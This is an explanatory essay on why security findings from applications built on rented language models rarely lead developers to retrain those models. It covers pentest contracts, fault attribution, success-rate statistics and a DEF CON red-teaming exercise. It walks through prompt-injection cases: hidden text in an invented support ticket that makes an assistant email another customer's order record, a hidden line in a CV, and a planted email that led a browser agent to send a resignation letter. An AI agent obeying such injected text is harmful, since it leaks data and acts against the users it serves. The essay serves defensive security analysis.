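# Why security findings from AI applications rarely change how models are trained

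## What a finding is and how it could reach a model

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numerical weights set during training. The developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable models. Many more companies, the deployers, rent a model from a developer and build an application on it, such as a help desk, a coding tool or a system that reads invoices. Security testers attack these applications, and each fault they write up is a finding. A finding is application-level if the testers showed it in the working application, with its instructions, tools, data and permissions in place, rather than in the model alone.

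A deployer can often fix its own application within days, but only the developer can change the underlying model, and the developer may never hear of the fault. That alone makes it plausible that such findings rarely change how developers train models. Most of the relevant events happen in private, though, so the claim needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### The parts of an application

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats the model, its prompts, stored data, tools, monitoring and human operators as one system, because text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can do a great deal of harm when the model can write to a database.

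An invented example makes the parts easier to see. An online retailer runs a support assistant on a rented model. The assistant reads customers' tickets, looks up orders and sends email. (The retailer, the assistant and every figure about them are made up.)

| Part | In the support assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights that turn text into a reply or a request to use a tool | The developer |
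| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as to discuss only the customer's own orders | The retailer |
| Retrieved data | Tickets, order records, help articles | The retailer picks the sources, but customers write the tickets |
| Tools | Order lookup and email | The retailer |
| Permissions | Which orders the lookup may return, and which addresses may receive mail | The retailer |
| Filters | Separate checks that can block a ticket, a reply or an action | The retailer, the developer or both |

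The retailer has some say over the model too. It chooses which one to rent, and sometimes it can train the model further on its own examples (fine-tuning). Mostly, though, it steers through the system prompt. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction carries a level of authority, and the model should put the higher level first when two instructions conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries and trains its models to respect them, application builders direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. (OpenAI calls the application builders "developers", which invites confusion. They are deployers.)

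A system prompt protects an application only as well as the model has been trained to follow it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a test application whose prompt listed the web addresses the model could request and told it to refuse all others. The prompt withstood four direct attacks on every model in the trial. The paper still advises against relying on such a prompt as the last defense, because models from different vendors differ in how reliably they follow instructions under attack, and the application builder cannot control this.

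A filter, by contrast, sits outside the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid secrets in system prompts and ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Fixed rules in separate code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. These results call for some caution because most of the team work for Swept AI, whose product the abstract recommends, and because a secret in a system prompt suits a filter well, since whoever writes the rule can know the secret in advance. A customer's address is harder to filter because it can be appropriate in one email and a breach in another.

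### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the people who look for them

A penetration test, or pentest, is a paid, time-limited attempt to break into a system that ends in a report to the client. Red teaming is a looser term for probing a model or product for behaviour its owner would not want. Staff, outside experts or automated attackers do the probing, often without a client.

Both kinds of tester use jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the text arrives in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (December 2025), gives the example of a recruiter's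 system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant jailbreaking. An older edition of *LLM01*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's widely used list of risks, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. The confusion matters in practice because the two attacks hurt different parties. A jailbreak defeats the developer's policy, so the developer has an obvious reason to act. An injection into a support ticket hurts the retailer and its customers first, so the developer can more easily regard it as somebody else's problem.

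Injection works because the system prompt, the ticket and the order record all reach the model as one run of tokens. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of the weaknesses in these applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Database software once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it by passing the user's text to the database in a form that it can never execute. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

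### The finding in the support assistant

The retailer orders a pentest. The tester opens an ordinary ticket about a late parcel and adds a paragraph in white letters on a white background. The paragraph tells the assistant to look up another customer's order and email the record to an address that the tester controls. What follows takes four moves:

1. The application pastes the whole ticket, hidden paragraph included, into the text that the model receives.
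2. The model produces a lookup request for the other customer's order.
3. The application runs the lookup, because the assistant's account can read every order.
4. The model produces an email containing the record, and the application sends it.

The attack works in 12 of 20 attempts. A partial success rate is normal because applications usually let the model choose each token partly at random, so the same ticket can lead to different replies. With only 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 39% and 78% (a 95% confidence interval), which makes it hard to show later that a new model does a little better. The failed attempts would matter little to a real attacker, because at 60% per ticket, and if the attempts are independent, at least one of two tickets succeeds 84% of the time.

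The tester used dummy records, so no customer lost anything. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, defines a flaw as a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of the system's stated or implied policy, so this finding would count as one. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. Incident counts can therefore be a poor guide to how many flaws testers find. OWASP's 2026 list put prompt injection first for the third year running, but raw incident numbers would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the numbers would also be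 low if attackers had seldom tried it.

### What it would mean to change training

NIST describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, the developer first trains the model on a small, carefully made set of ideal answers. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Adversarial training is also part of post-training. The developer trains the model on attacks that currently succeed so that it learns to resist them.

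Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so the hidden paragraph that fools the assistant once can fool it again, even after people have read the pentest report. For the finding to affect training, the developer has to turn it into training material, such as a practice ticket that rewards the model for ignoring the hidden text. The developer then has to train a new version on that material and release it, and the retailer has to switch to it. Adding a sentence to the system prompt or updating a filter doesn't train the model, even if the filter is itself a small trained model.

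### Whose application it is

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own models, and Anthropic does the same with Claude Code. In first-party products like these, one company controls nearly everything listed in the table above. Most of the public cases in which a finding reached training come from such products.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the whole route from security findings to a change in a model's weights. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, a model that takes actions on the user's behalf. OpenAI built an automated attacker to search for prompt injections that would work against the agent. In one attack it found, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead.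 OpenAI trained a new version of the model against attacks the automated attacker had found, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around the model. The post is the company's own account and gives no attack success rates from before and after these changes.

The Atlas attack looks much like the one on the retailer's assistant, with an email in place of a ticket. But the finding had a far shorter route to training, because the people who found the fault and the people who trained the model worked for the same company, had full access to the model and its reasoning, and needed no client's permission to pass the attack along.

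Data from use also travels more easily inside a developer's own products. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that the company may train on conversations from its services for individuals unless the user opts out. By default it does not train on data from business customers or from the interface through which deployers rent its models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets the same default for commercial customers, with an exception: if a customer explicitly reports feedback or a bug, Anthropic may use the related chats for training. So 12 successful attacks on the retailer's assistant would normally stay out of the training data unless somebody chose to send them in. (Even where the terms allow training on a conversation, that is no sign that anyone picked out the attack in it.)

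Reporting a finding is not simple either. Longpre and colleagues found that the reporting forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover only each company's own systems, and that organisations that receive a report do not pass it on to others by default. A flaw in a retailer's product that is built on a developer's model does not fit these forms well.

### Seven steps and four outcomes

For the support-assistant finding to change a model, it has to get through all of these:

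1. **Attribution.** Somebody works out how far the fault lies in the model and how far in the retailer's application.
2. **Release.** The retailer, as the client, lets the finding leave the confidential report.
3. **Report.** The finding reaches the developer through a channel that accepts it.
4. **Triage.** The developer's staff decide whether it is valid, how severe it is and which team should have it.
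5. **Choice of repair.** That team decides that retraining is worth doing.
6. **Training.** The developer turns the finding into training material and uses it.
7. **Check.** Somebody tests whether the later model resists the attack, and whether this finding had anything to do with it.

Most findings can be lost along this route without anyone acting in bad faith. If four in five findings survived each step, about 21% would survive all seven. If half did, fewer than 1% would. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and the real steps are not independent, because a severe finding is more likely to survive each one.

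A finding can lead to an application change, a filter, retraining or nothing. The retailer might limit the lookup to orders belonging to the customer who wrote the ticket. The retailer or the developer might add a filter that stops emails containing someone else's record. The developer might retrain the model. These changes can be combined, and in the Atlas case OpenAI both retrained the model and made changes outside it.

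It is hard to count how often findings lead to retraining. Pentest reports belong to the clients who paid for them, so most findings are not public. The number that led to retraining is also uncertain. A developer may train against hidden instructions in general because of its own red teaming, and the retailer's attack may then stop working even though nobody at the developer ever saw it. Or a report may enter the training material, and the attack may still work on the new model.

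A low rate isn't necessarily bad, either. David C says training can help make injection harder, but wants designers to rely more on fixed limits outside the model, assuming that attackers will sometimes fool it. When OWASP (2026) announced its new list, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, gave similar advice. In the support assistant, a lookup that returns only the ticket-writer's own orders would stop this leak even if the hidden text fooled the model 20 times out of 20. But it wouldn't protect the next company that rents the same model and gives it an email tool.

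## Deciding whether the fault lies in the model or the application

The support assistant's leak required both a model that followed instructions in a hidden paragraph and an application that let the assistant read every customer's orders. With some justification, the developer can blame the retailer's permissions and the retailer can blame the model. To help locate the fault, a tester changes one part of the system at a time and repeats the attack, a method researchers call ablation.

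Ablation only works if everything else stays the same. *SecureGARD* (2026), which tests a defence for agents that use tools, removes one component of the defence at a time and keeps the test cases, model settings and limit on tool calls fixed. The support assistant's tester also needs to count how often the model requests the other customer's order separately from how often the record actually leaves the company. If the logs show 14 requests and 12 leaked records in the 20 attempts, the number of requests mostly reflects the model's behaviour, while the number of leaks depends on the whole application.

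### Five changes to try

The simplest change is to leave out the application and send the ticket straight to the model developer's API. The tester should include descriptions of the lookup and email tools, since the model can't misuse a lookup tool it doesn't have. If the model still requests the other customer's order, the developer can reproduce the fault without the retailer's help, which makes the report much more useful. If the model ignores the hidden paragraph, it could still be at fault, because the attack may need the retailer's system prompt or a long thread of earlier messages to work.

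A direct call may not test the model alone either, because the developer may run filters on its own servers. *Mjolnir* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that look for security holes in firmware, logs four events separately: a block by the provider's filter, a refusal in plain text, a refusal inside a correctly formatted answer, and an answer that fails a format check. The paper reports 11 blocks and refusals in 34 runs, and 8 format failures. A tester who combined these events might attribute a filter's block to the model's training, or mistake a garbled answer for resistance.

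The tester can also keep the application and swap in another model. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark of how well models discover software vulnerabilities, treats each test subject as a model plus a scaffold, the software that manages the model's tools, context and permissions. Its controlled comparisons hold the scaffold fixed. If the leak rate in the support assistant falls from 60% to 5% with a different model, the choice of model clearly matters. But a model that is bad at using tools will also leak very little, so the tester should also check that the assistant still answers ordinary tickets. If every model leaks, the cause could be a weakness that all current models share, or a prompt and a set of tools that would make any model leak.

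The swap works the other way round as well, with the same model in a different application. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) ran Gemini 3 Pro in three agent frameworks, and leaving out a required tool call accounted for 52.1%, 52.8% and 54.7% of its failures. So the mix of failures seems to travel with the model. (These are shares of the failures, so they don't show whether the model failed equally often in all three.)

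Removing the system prompt shows how much the retailer's instructions affected the leak rate. If the rate rises, the instructions were giving some protection. If it falls, something in them may have made the attack easier, such as a line telling the assistant to carry out whatever the ticket requests. But without the prompt, the model is no longer told that it is a support assistant, and that alone may stop it from using the tools. Removing only the suspect sentence is a cleaner test. Neither test shows whether the model should have coped with a badly worded prompt, because that depends on what the developer has promised.

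Changing the permissions gives the clearest result. Limiting the lookup to the ticket-writer's own orders stops this leak, but the logs could still contain requests from the model for the other order in about 14 of 20 attempts, all denied.

Last, the tester can switch the filter off. If leaks become more common, the filter was stopping some of them. If nothing changes, the filter either doesn't recognise this attack or isn't connected properly. The filter's settings also affect the result. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that weakens any instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. With the same model and the same attack, reducing that weakening by one step raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 12.17%. The agent also did better on ordinary tasks at the weaker setting, so a deployer might choose it. The tester can't switch off a filter that the developer runs on its own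 servers, so it remains unclear how much of the result is due to the model.

### When several parts are at fault

A more resistant model, a narrower lookup, or an email tool that could write only to the ticket's author would each have stopped the support assistant's leak, so each change makes a different part look like the cause. The tests only show where a repair would work, and there can be several such places.

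Testing one part at a time can also miss interactions between parts. If two filters each catch the attack, switching off either one changes nothing, and both look useless. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a review of an AI agent that acts through many tools and channels, concludes that every layer adds risks that amplify the others. Testing every combination would address this, but five parts with two states each make 32 combinations, and 200 attempts at each would take 6,400 runs.

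Reading the logs takes less work. An analyst looks for the earliest step that made the final result go wrong, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls failure attribution. Doing this by hand is still a lot of work, so researchers give the log to a language model and ask it to identify the step. The study found that the model's internal activations held substantially more information about the right step than its written answer did, so these automated verdicts are worse than they could be. They may also name a single cause when a failure has several. *Co-Harness* (2026) has a model pick exactly one root cause from six. Five are faults in the surrounding software, such as an ambiguous prompt or a badly described tool, and the sixth is an error by the agent itself. Explaining the support assistant's leak would require at least two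 of these causes.

Outsiders often have no log of what an agent did at each step. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined public reports of failures in coding assistants and found that they rarely include one. The paper still sorted a sample of 15 reports by hand and attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the scaffold, but that sample is too small to tell whether models cause most such failures.

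The retailer has little reason to pay for the remaining tests, which would mostly benefit the developer and other deployers of the same model. It ordered a pentest to find out whether customers' records were safe, and narrowing the lookup makes them safer by the end of the week. Many findings probably lead to a fix in the application without anyone learning whether the model was also at fault.

### Why one success proves little

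In ordinary software, one working attack is usually enough to establish a fault, because the same input produces the same fault again. A model that picks its tokens partly at random can respond differently to the same input. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, written by the organisers of a 2024 public test of a language model, points out that even a system that behaves properly 99% of the time will fail about once in every 100 tries. A patient tester can therefore find a failure in almost any system. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, which may be enough if a single leak would be a disaster, but it gives almost no information about how often the failure happens.

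The support assistant leaked in 12 of 20 attempts, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 36% to 81% for the true leak rate. (If the true rate were at the lower end, 12 or more leaks would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of 12 or fewer at the upper end. The 39% to 78% given earlier comes from a common approximation.) If the developer accepts only attacks that work at least half the time, as OpenAI does in one of its bounty programmes, the observed 60% meets the threshold, but the true rate may be below it.

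| Result | Exact 95% interval for the true rate | Is the true rate above 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% | Unknown |
| 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% | Unknown |
| 60 of 100 | 49.7% to 69.7% | Very probably, but it just misses |
| 120 of 200 | 53% to 67% | Yes |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% | No |

The last row matters after a repair. An attack that fails 20 times in a row may still work one time in ten.

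Comparing two versions of the system takes more attempts than most people expect. Suppose the leak happens in 12 of 20 attempts with one model and 6 of 20 with another. Although the second rate is half the first, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in nine if the two models were equally vulnerable (by Fisher's exact test).

Running the same ticket 200 times gives a good estimate for that ticket but none for a reworded one. The developer would learn more about the general weakness from running 20 different tickets ten times each. But runs of the same ticket tend to have the same result, so a simple confidence interval that treats these 200 runs as independent would be too narrow.

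The tester should also keep the application's own settings, including temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Setting it to zero makes results more repeatable, but the tester may then be measuring a system that nobody runs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, tested their models' safety at a temperature of 0.7 and reported the average of three runs. They had found that their reasoning models degenerated quickly at low temperatures.

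### The OLMo exercise at DEF CON

In August 2024 a public exercise ran into nearly all of these problems within two days. AI Village, which runs AI events at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, invited attendees to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. A second Ai2 model, WildGuard, served as the filter. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Staff from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the vendor and judged the reports.

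To win, a participant had to show that OLMo fell short of its model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims unachievable. AI Village's *Rubric* graded reports on significance, consistency with published tests, and evidence. For evidence, participants had to explain how they had sampled and processed their data and how much they had collected. The previous year, AI Village had instead rewarded single examples of bad behaviour.

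Many participants submitted single examples anyway. The judges sent most reports back at the first review, usually because they showed another instance of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw. After half a day, the organisers raised the award for a flaw that required a change to the model card from $50 to $500, and added a $50 award for single prompts whose results contradicted the card's claims.

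The $50 tier gave newcomers a sense of progress, but it also made jailbreaks worth mass-producing. The judges reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then ruled that a jailbreak could earn only the $500 award, and only with evidence of a more general failure. One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and the new rule, but went on to win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the earlier $50 payments and the move to a higher standard.

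*How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows what the higher standard meant in practice. Its author won the prize for the best single report by asking OLMo to summarise laws that don't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and OLMo made up their contents. The author had eight such prompts, with success statistics for each, but the judges asked for 20, so the author wrote 12 more. In *GRT2 Review*, another participant, Farley, describes resubmitting a report with nine more prompts and the percentage of incorrect responses.

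While processing the reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system sent OLMo a new prompt with added instructions to refuse, but OLMo could still answer. A stricter connection would have returned a fixed refusal. The permissive one made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see it. Since the vast majority of reports attacked the card's claims about content filtering, many apparent flaws in the model were partly flaws in how the two models were connected.

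The filter test would have settled this by putting in a fixed refusal and rerunning the attacks to see which still worked. McGregor and colleagues give no such comparison, so the share of the flaws that belonged to OLMo itself remains unknown. This was a favourable case, because people from the institute that had built both models were in the room, yet they still learned about the setting only from the reports. A retailer and a developer who never speak to each other would find it much harder to locate the fault.

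The accepted reports changed OLMo's documentation. After the reports on legal advice, for example, the model card included a warning that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and could not replace a qualified professional. On training, McGregor and colleagues wrote only that the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard would benefit from the reports.

Later releases show little sign that the exercise's findings changed how Ai2 trained its models. Ai2's card for *OLMo-2-0325-32B-Instruct*, a model released in March 2025, warns of "limited safety training" and the lack of an automatic filter, and doesn't mention the exercise. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues reused safety prompts from an earlier Ai2 project, most of them from two datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. *WildGuard* (2024), published before the exercise, describes the training part of WildGuardMix as a blend of synthetic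 prompts, real conversations and existing examples written by annotators. According to a listing Ai2 had online in November 2024, WildGuardMix was last updated in June and WildJailbreak on 8 August, the day before the exercise opened.

The newer card, for Ai2's *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, doesn't include the legal warning. It says only that the models can produce harmful content and that users should check facts, though it links to Ai2's separate guidelines for responsible use. Ai2 documentation outside the model card had already ruled out legal advice in 2024.

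Test scores don't show whether Ai2 used the reports either. On a set of well-known jailbreaks called Do Anything Now, Ettinger and colleagues found that the larger instruction-following model refused 85.2% of the time, up from 73.3% for its OLMo 2 predecessor, while the smaller model's rate fell from 92.0% to 75.2%. Ai2 may still have used some of the reports, since 200 reports among the roughly 90,000 safety prompts in one Olmo 3 training set could easily have no visible effect. Dreadnode, which supplied the exercise's test interface, has published the raw data, and Ai2 publishes its training data, so anyone can search the training data for material from the exercise, which outsiders can't do with the large commercial developers' models.

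### What a developer needs in the report

A product name isn't enough to identify a model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve released versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model, taken from different stages and branches of its training. On one set of unsafe requests, the base version gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the final reasoning version, 3.9% for the final instruction-following version and 3.0% for an earlier instruction-following version. A developer who tried to reproduce an attack on the wrong version could easily conclude that the report was mistaken.

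For the support assistant, a usable report might look like this (the longer run is as invented as the rest of the example):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The developer's name for the model, and whether the retailer has fine-tuned it |
| Version | The full version name and the dates of the tests |
| Access route | Through the retailer's application, then by direct call with the same tool descriptions |
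| Settings | Temperature, system prompt, tool permissions, and which filters were on |
| Success rate | Model requested the other order in 140 of 200 attempts; record leaked in 120 |
| Variants tried | Visible text, other wordings, another language and a narrower lookup, with the count for each, including those that failed |

The failed variants are easy to leave out, but they help the developer see what the attack depends on. For instance, if the hidden paragraph works in English but never in German, that is a clue to where the training fell short.

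With this much detail, the developer could rerun the attack without access to the retailer's systems, provided the retailer agrees to release the report.

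## Getting a finding out of a confidential security test

The retailer now holds a report that the model's developer could use but doesn't know exists. This is normal, because the developer has no part in a pentest. The client orders the test and agrees with the testing company on which system to attack and how much work to put in. The testers rate each fault by severity and report it to the client, who chooses which faults to repair and can ask the testers to try the attack again.

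### Who owns the findings

Under Cobalt's *Platform Services Agreement* (2025), the standard contract of a US company that sells pentests, the client owns the findings. Cobalt has to keep them confidential even after the contract ends, and the outside testers it hires work under terms at least as strict. If Cobalt disclosed a finding without permission, the client could seek a court order and damages, capped at $500,000 or three times its fees for the past year, whichever is less. (The archive beside Cobalt's *Privacy Policy* (2025) shows that the company has replaced this contract twice since, so a current client should read its own copy.)

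Other testing companies have similar terms. Under the *Master Service Agreement* (2026) of Cognisys, a British firm, the client owns whatever the testers produce specifically for it, and both sides sign a separate confidentiality agreement. HackerOne, whose platform connects companies with outside testers, also gives clients ownership of their reports in its customer terms (2026). Three contracts are a small sample, and large clients often negotiate their own.

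So the tester needs the retailer's consent to tell the developer about the hidden paragraph. The retailer has more freedom, since Cobalt lets clients share a report for legitimate business purposes, within limits, and warning a supplier about a fault in its product seems to qualify. But the clauses on ownership and confidentiality don't require either of them to tell the developer.

Cobalt and Cognisys both reserve the right to use general know-how from one job on the next, so the tester who thought of hiding white text in a ticket can still try the idea on other clients. They could also build a mock support assistant on the same model, repeat the attack there and report it to the developer as their own research. But it's hard to separate general know-how from the client's confidential finding, so the tester would be taking a legal risk, and the work would take several days and be unpaid.

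### What the retailer can do with the report

The retailer can repair its application without telling anyone. Narrowing the lookup protects its customers within days, and until then, the fewer people who know about the attack, the better. Companies also dislike talking about their security problems. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* (April 2026) reports that 20% of organisations surveyed said they had had a security incident involving a language model, 18% were unsure, and 19% preferred not to answer. A pentest finding is less embarrassing than an incident, but a company that won't answer a survey question about incidents seems unlikely to volunteer a report to a supplier.

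The advice clients get also steers them towards fixing the problem privately. Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, tells them to block the model's access to data rather than wait for vendors, whose fixes often come too late. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) describes four findings from real tests, including one in which a fraud-detection system revealed personal data after a prompt injection. Nearly all the repairs it recommends for them are changes to the application, such as tighter access to data, stricter checks on input and output, and limits on the number of requests. None of the four write-ups recommends telling the model's developer. This advice is often sensible for the client, but it leaves the model's weakness in place.

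The retailer can also report the finding to the model's developer and ask for a fix. This makes most sense when the retailer can't fully repair the application itself, perhaps because the assistant needs to read many customers' orders. The developer may know that a newer model resists the attack, or may have a filter to offer. But one retailer has little leverage over a large developer, which may just tell it to limit which orders the assistant can look up, and some developers have no channel for such reports.

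A report to the supplier could also lead it to ask whether the test was permitted. HackerOne requires clients to hold the rights needed to authorise tests of other companies' software and services, and Cobalt's contract contains a similar requirement. A retailer that never checked whether the developer's terms allowed attacks on the model might not want to draw attention to the test.

Many companies don't get much security information from their suppliers. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, half the respondents wanted more regular reports on how software suppliers find and prevent vulnerabilities. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*, reported that 86% of organisations used vendors' tools without proof of security testing. Even when a supplier provides proof, it may leave out the findings. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026), which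 covers a product called Qualified, describes the tests and their scope but not what they found.

Finally, the retailer can let the tester report the fault to the developer. This saves the retailer work, because the tester understands the attack and can answer the developer's questions. If the next model resists the attack, the retailer gets a second layer of protection behind the narrower lookup, and so do other companies that rent the model. But the retailer has to pay for the lawyer's time, and people might work out whose assistant leaked.

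The retailer can allow a confidential report to the developer while refusing publication, such as a conference talk. It can also repair the lookup first, so that the details are of little use to anyone who wants its customers' records. This looks like the best course for the support assistant, but neither the tester nor the retailer has much reason to suggest it.

### What Cobalt's figures show

Cobalt's contract lets it compile anonymous statistics from its tests, so the public can learn roughly how many serious findings clients fix, though the findings stay private. Cobalt removes the clients' details and sends the data to the Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, for analysis. The table combines figures from Cobalt's announcement with those from the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) and *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026).

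| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Pentests of all kinds | More than 16,000 over ten years | More than 16,500 over five years |
| Findings rated high risk, all tests | 13% | 12% |
| Findings rated high risk, language-model tests | 32% | 32% |
| High-risk findings resolved, language-model tests | 21% | 38% |

("High risk" here includes anything rated higher still. The 2025 report called these findings "serious".)

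Of every 100 findings from language-model tests in the 2026 report, 32 were rated high risk. Clients had resolved about 12 of those and left 20 open. No other kind of test had a lower resolution rate.

The rise from 21% to 38% is encouraging but hard to interpret. The two reports cover different periods, and Cobalt began testing language models only in 2022, so many findings may appear in both. In that case, clients either resolved more of the old findings or resolved the new ones at a rate well above 38%. For example, if the number of findings had doubled and clients had resolved no more of the old ones, they would have had to resolve 55% of the new ones to reach 38% overall. Cobalt's announcement doesn't include the number of language-model tests, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

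Cobalt's announcement says that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but the 38% probably shouldn't be compared with that number. Wade Baker, a co-founder of Cyentia, explains in Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* (2026) that the 86% is the median across organisations, and that only about half of all high-risk findings get resolved when they are pooled. Suppose two clients have ten findings each and fix nine, and a third has 80 and fixes 32. The median client has fixed 90% of its findings, but the three together have fixed 50 out of 100. The 38% appears to be a pooled figure, and if so, the fair comparison is with Baker's half. Cyentia's 2025 page put the pooled rate for serious findings higher, at 69%. Language-model findings do badly against either pooled rate, but the gap is much smaller than 38% against 86% suggests.

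It also isn't clear exactly which findings the analysts counted as "resolved" for the 38%. Under Cobalt's client guide, *Finding States*, a finding is "Fixed" when testers try the attack again and can't reproduce it, and "Accepted Risk" when the client decides to live with the fault. An older version, *Finding States* (2023), grouped three states under "Resolved", so the word may once have covered more than repairs.

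An attack can also fail a retest by luck, since one that works 60% of the time will fail a single retest 40% of the time even if nobody has changed anything. A finding might be marked "Fixed" because the developer released a better model, without any work by the client.

Ollmann attributes the low resolution rate largely to faults inside the models, which clients often can't fix. This is consistent with the 2025 report, in which clients who did resolve a serious language-model finding took only 19 days on average, the shortest for any kind of test. Cobalt says they fixed the easy faults and those that didn't depend on a model provider. But in the same report, Cobalt also blames a lack of expertise, pressure to launch quickly and clients who accept the risk. And nearly three in ten findings from its language-model tests in 2024 were SQL injection or stored cross-site scripting (malicious code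 that a website saves and later runs in other visitors' browsers), familiar web faults that the client can fix without touching the model. That count covers findings of every severity, so the mix may be different among high-risk ones. Cobalt also sells the continuous testing that Ollmann recommends as the answer.

All the test data come from one company's clients, who cared enough about security to pay for a test. Other deployers may well fix fewer of their security problems.

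None of these figures shows how many findings reached a model's developer, which is their main limitation as evidence about training. If the retailer narrows its lookup, testers can no longer reproduce the leak and Cobalt would mark the finding as fixed, though the model is as easy to fool as before. The resolution rate could therefore be 100% without any developer hearing of a fault. A finding that stays open may be one the retailer has ignored, or one it has reported to the developer and is still waiting on.

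### Why the developer may not see the attack in its own records

The developer's servers processed all of the tester's attempts, including the hidden paragraph, so it might seem that the developer could find the attack there without help.

OpenAI's terms with business customers make this unlikely. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised to use customers' content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It ruled out using the content to develop or improve its services. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quoted the same promise in July 2026, with an exception for customers who explicitly agree. Anthropic has a similar default, except for chats that a customer reports.

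The permission to prevent abuse gives OpenAI some room to look for attacks. But the support assistant's leak would be hard to spot, because the requests come from the retailer's normal account and the assistant routinely looks up an order and then sends an email. An automated monitor would have to detect that the order belonged to someone other than the ticket's author, or that the instruction came from hidden text. Even if it did, a cautious lawyer would probably want the customer's agreement before OpenAI trained a model to resist the attack, because that training would improve the service as well as help to prevent abuse.

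Some deployers also arrange for the developer to retain none of their data. The developer then has no record to search, even if the retailer reports the attack and gives the exact times. The retailer has to keep its own logs if it wants the attack to be investigable later.

These restrictions are reasonable because support tickets contain names, addresses and complaints, and few retailers would rent a model from a company that trained on them freely. Cobalt, like those retailers, deploys a chatbot built on another company's model. Its privacy policy says the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model and OpenAI stores what users type, but this data isn't used to train the model. If someone tricked that chatbot, the attack could remain in OpenAI's storage without ever affecting a later model.

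### A disclosure clause

Both obstacles are easiest to deal with before the test, when there is no embarrassing finding to argue about. Cobalt's standard contract allows this, because an individual sales order overrides the general terms and can authorise disclosure. The pentest terms of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, offer some precedent for such a clause. They let CIS share relevant parts of a client's confidential information with its security partners, including federal ones, if those partners agree to protect it.

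The retailer and its tester could agree to something like this:

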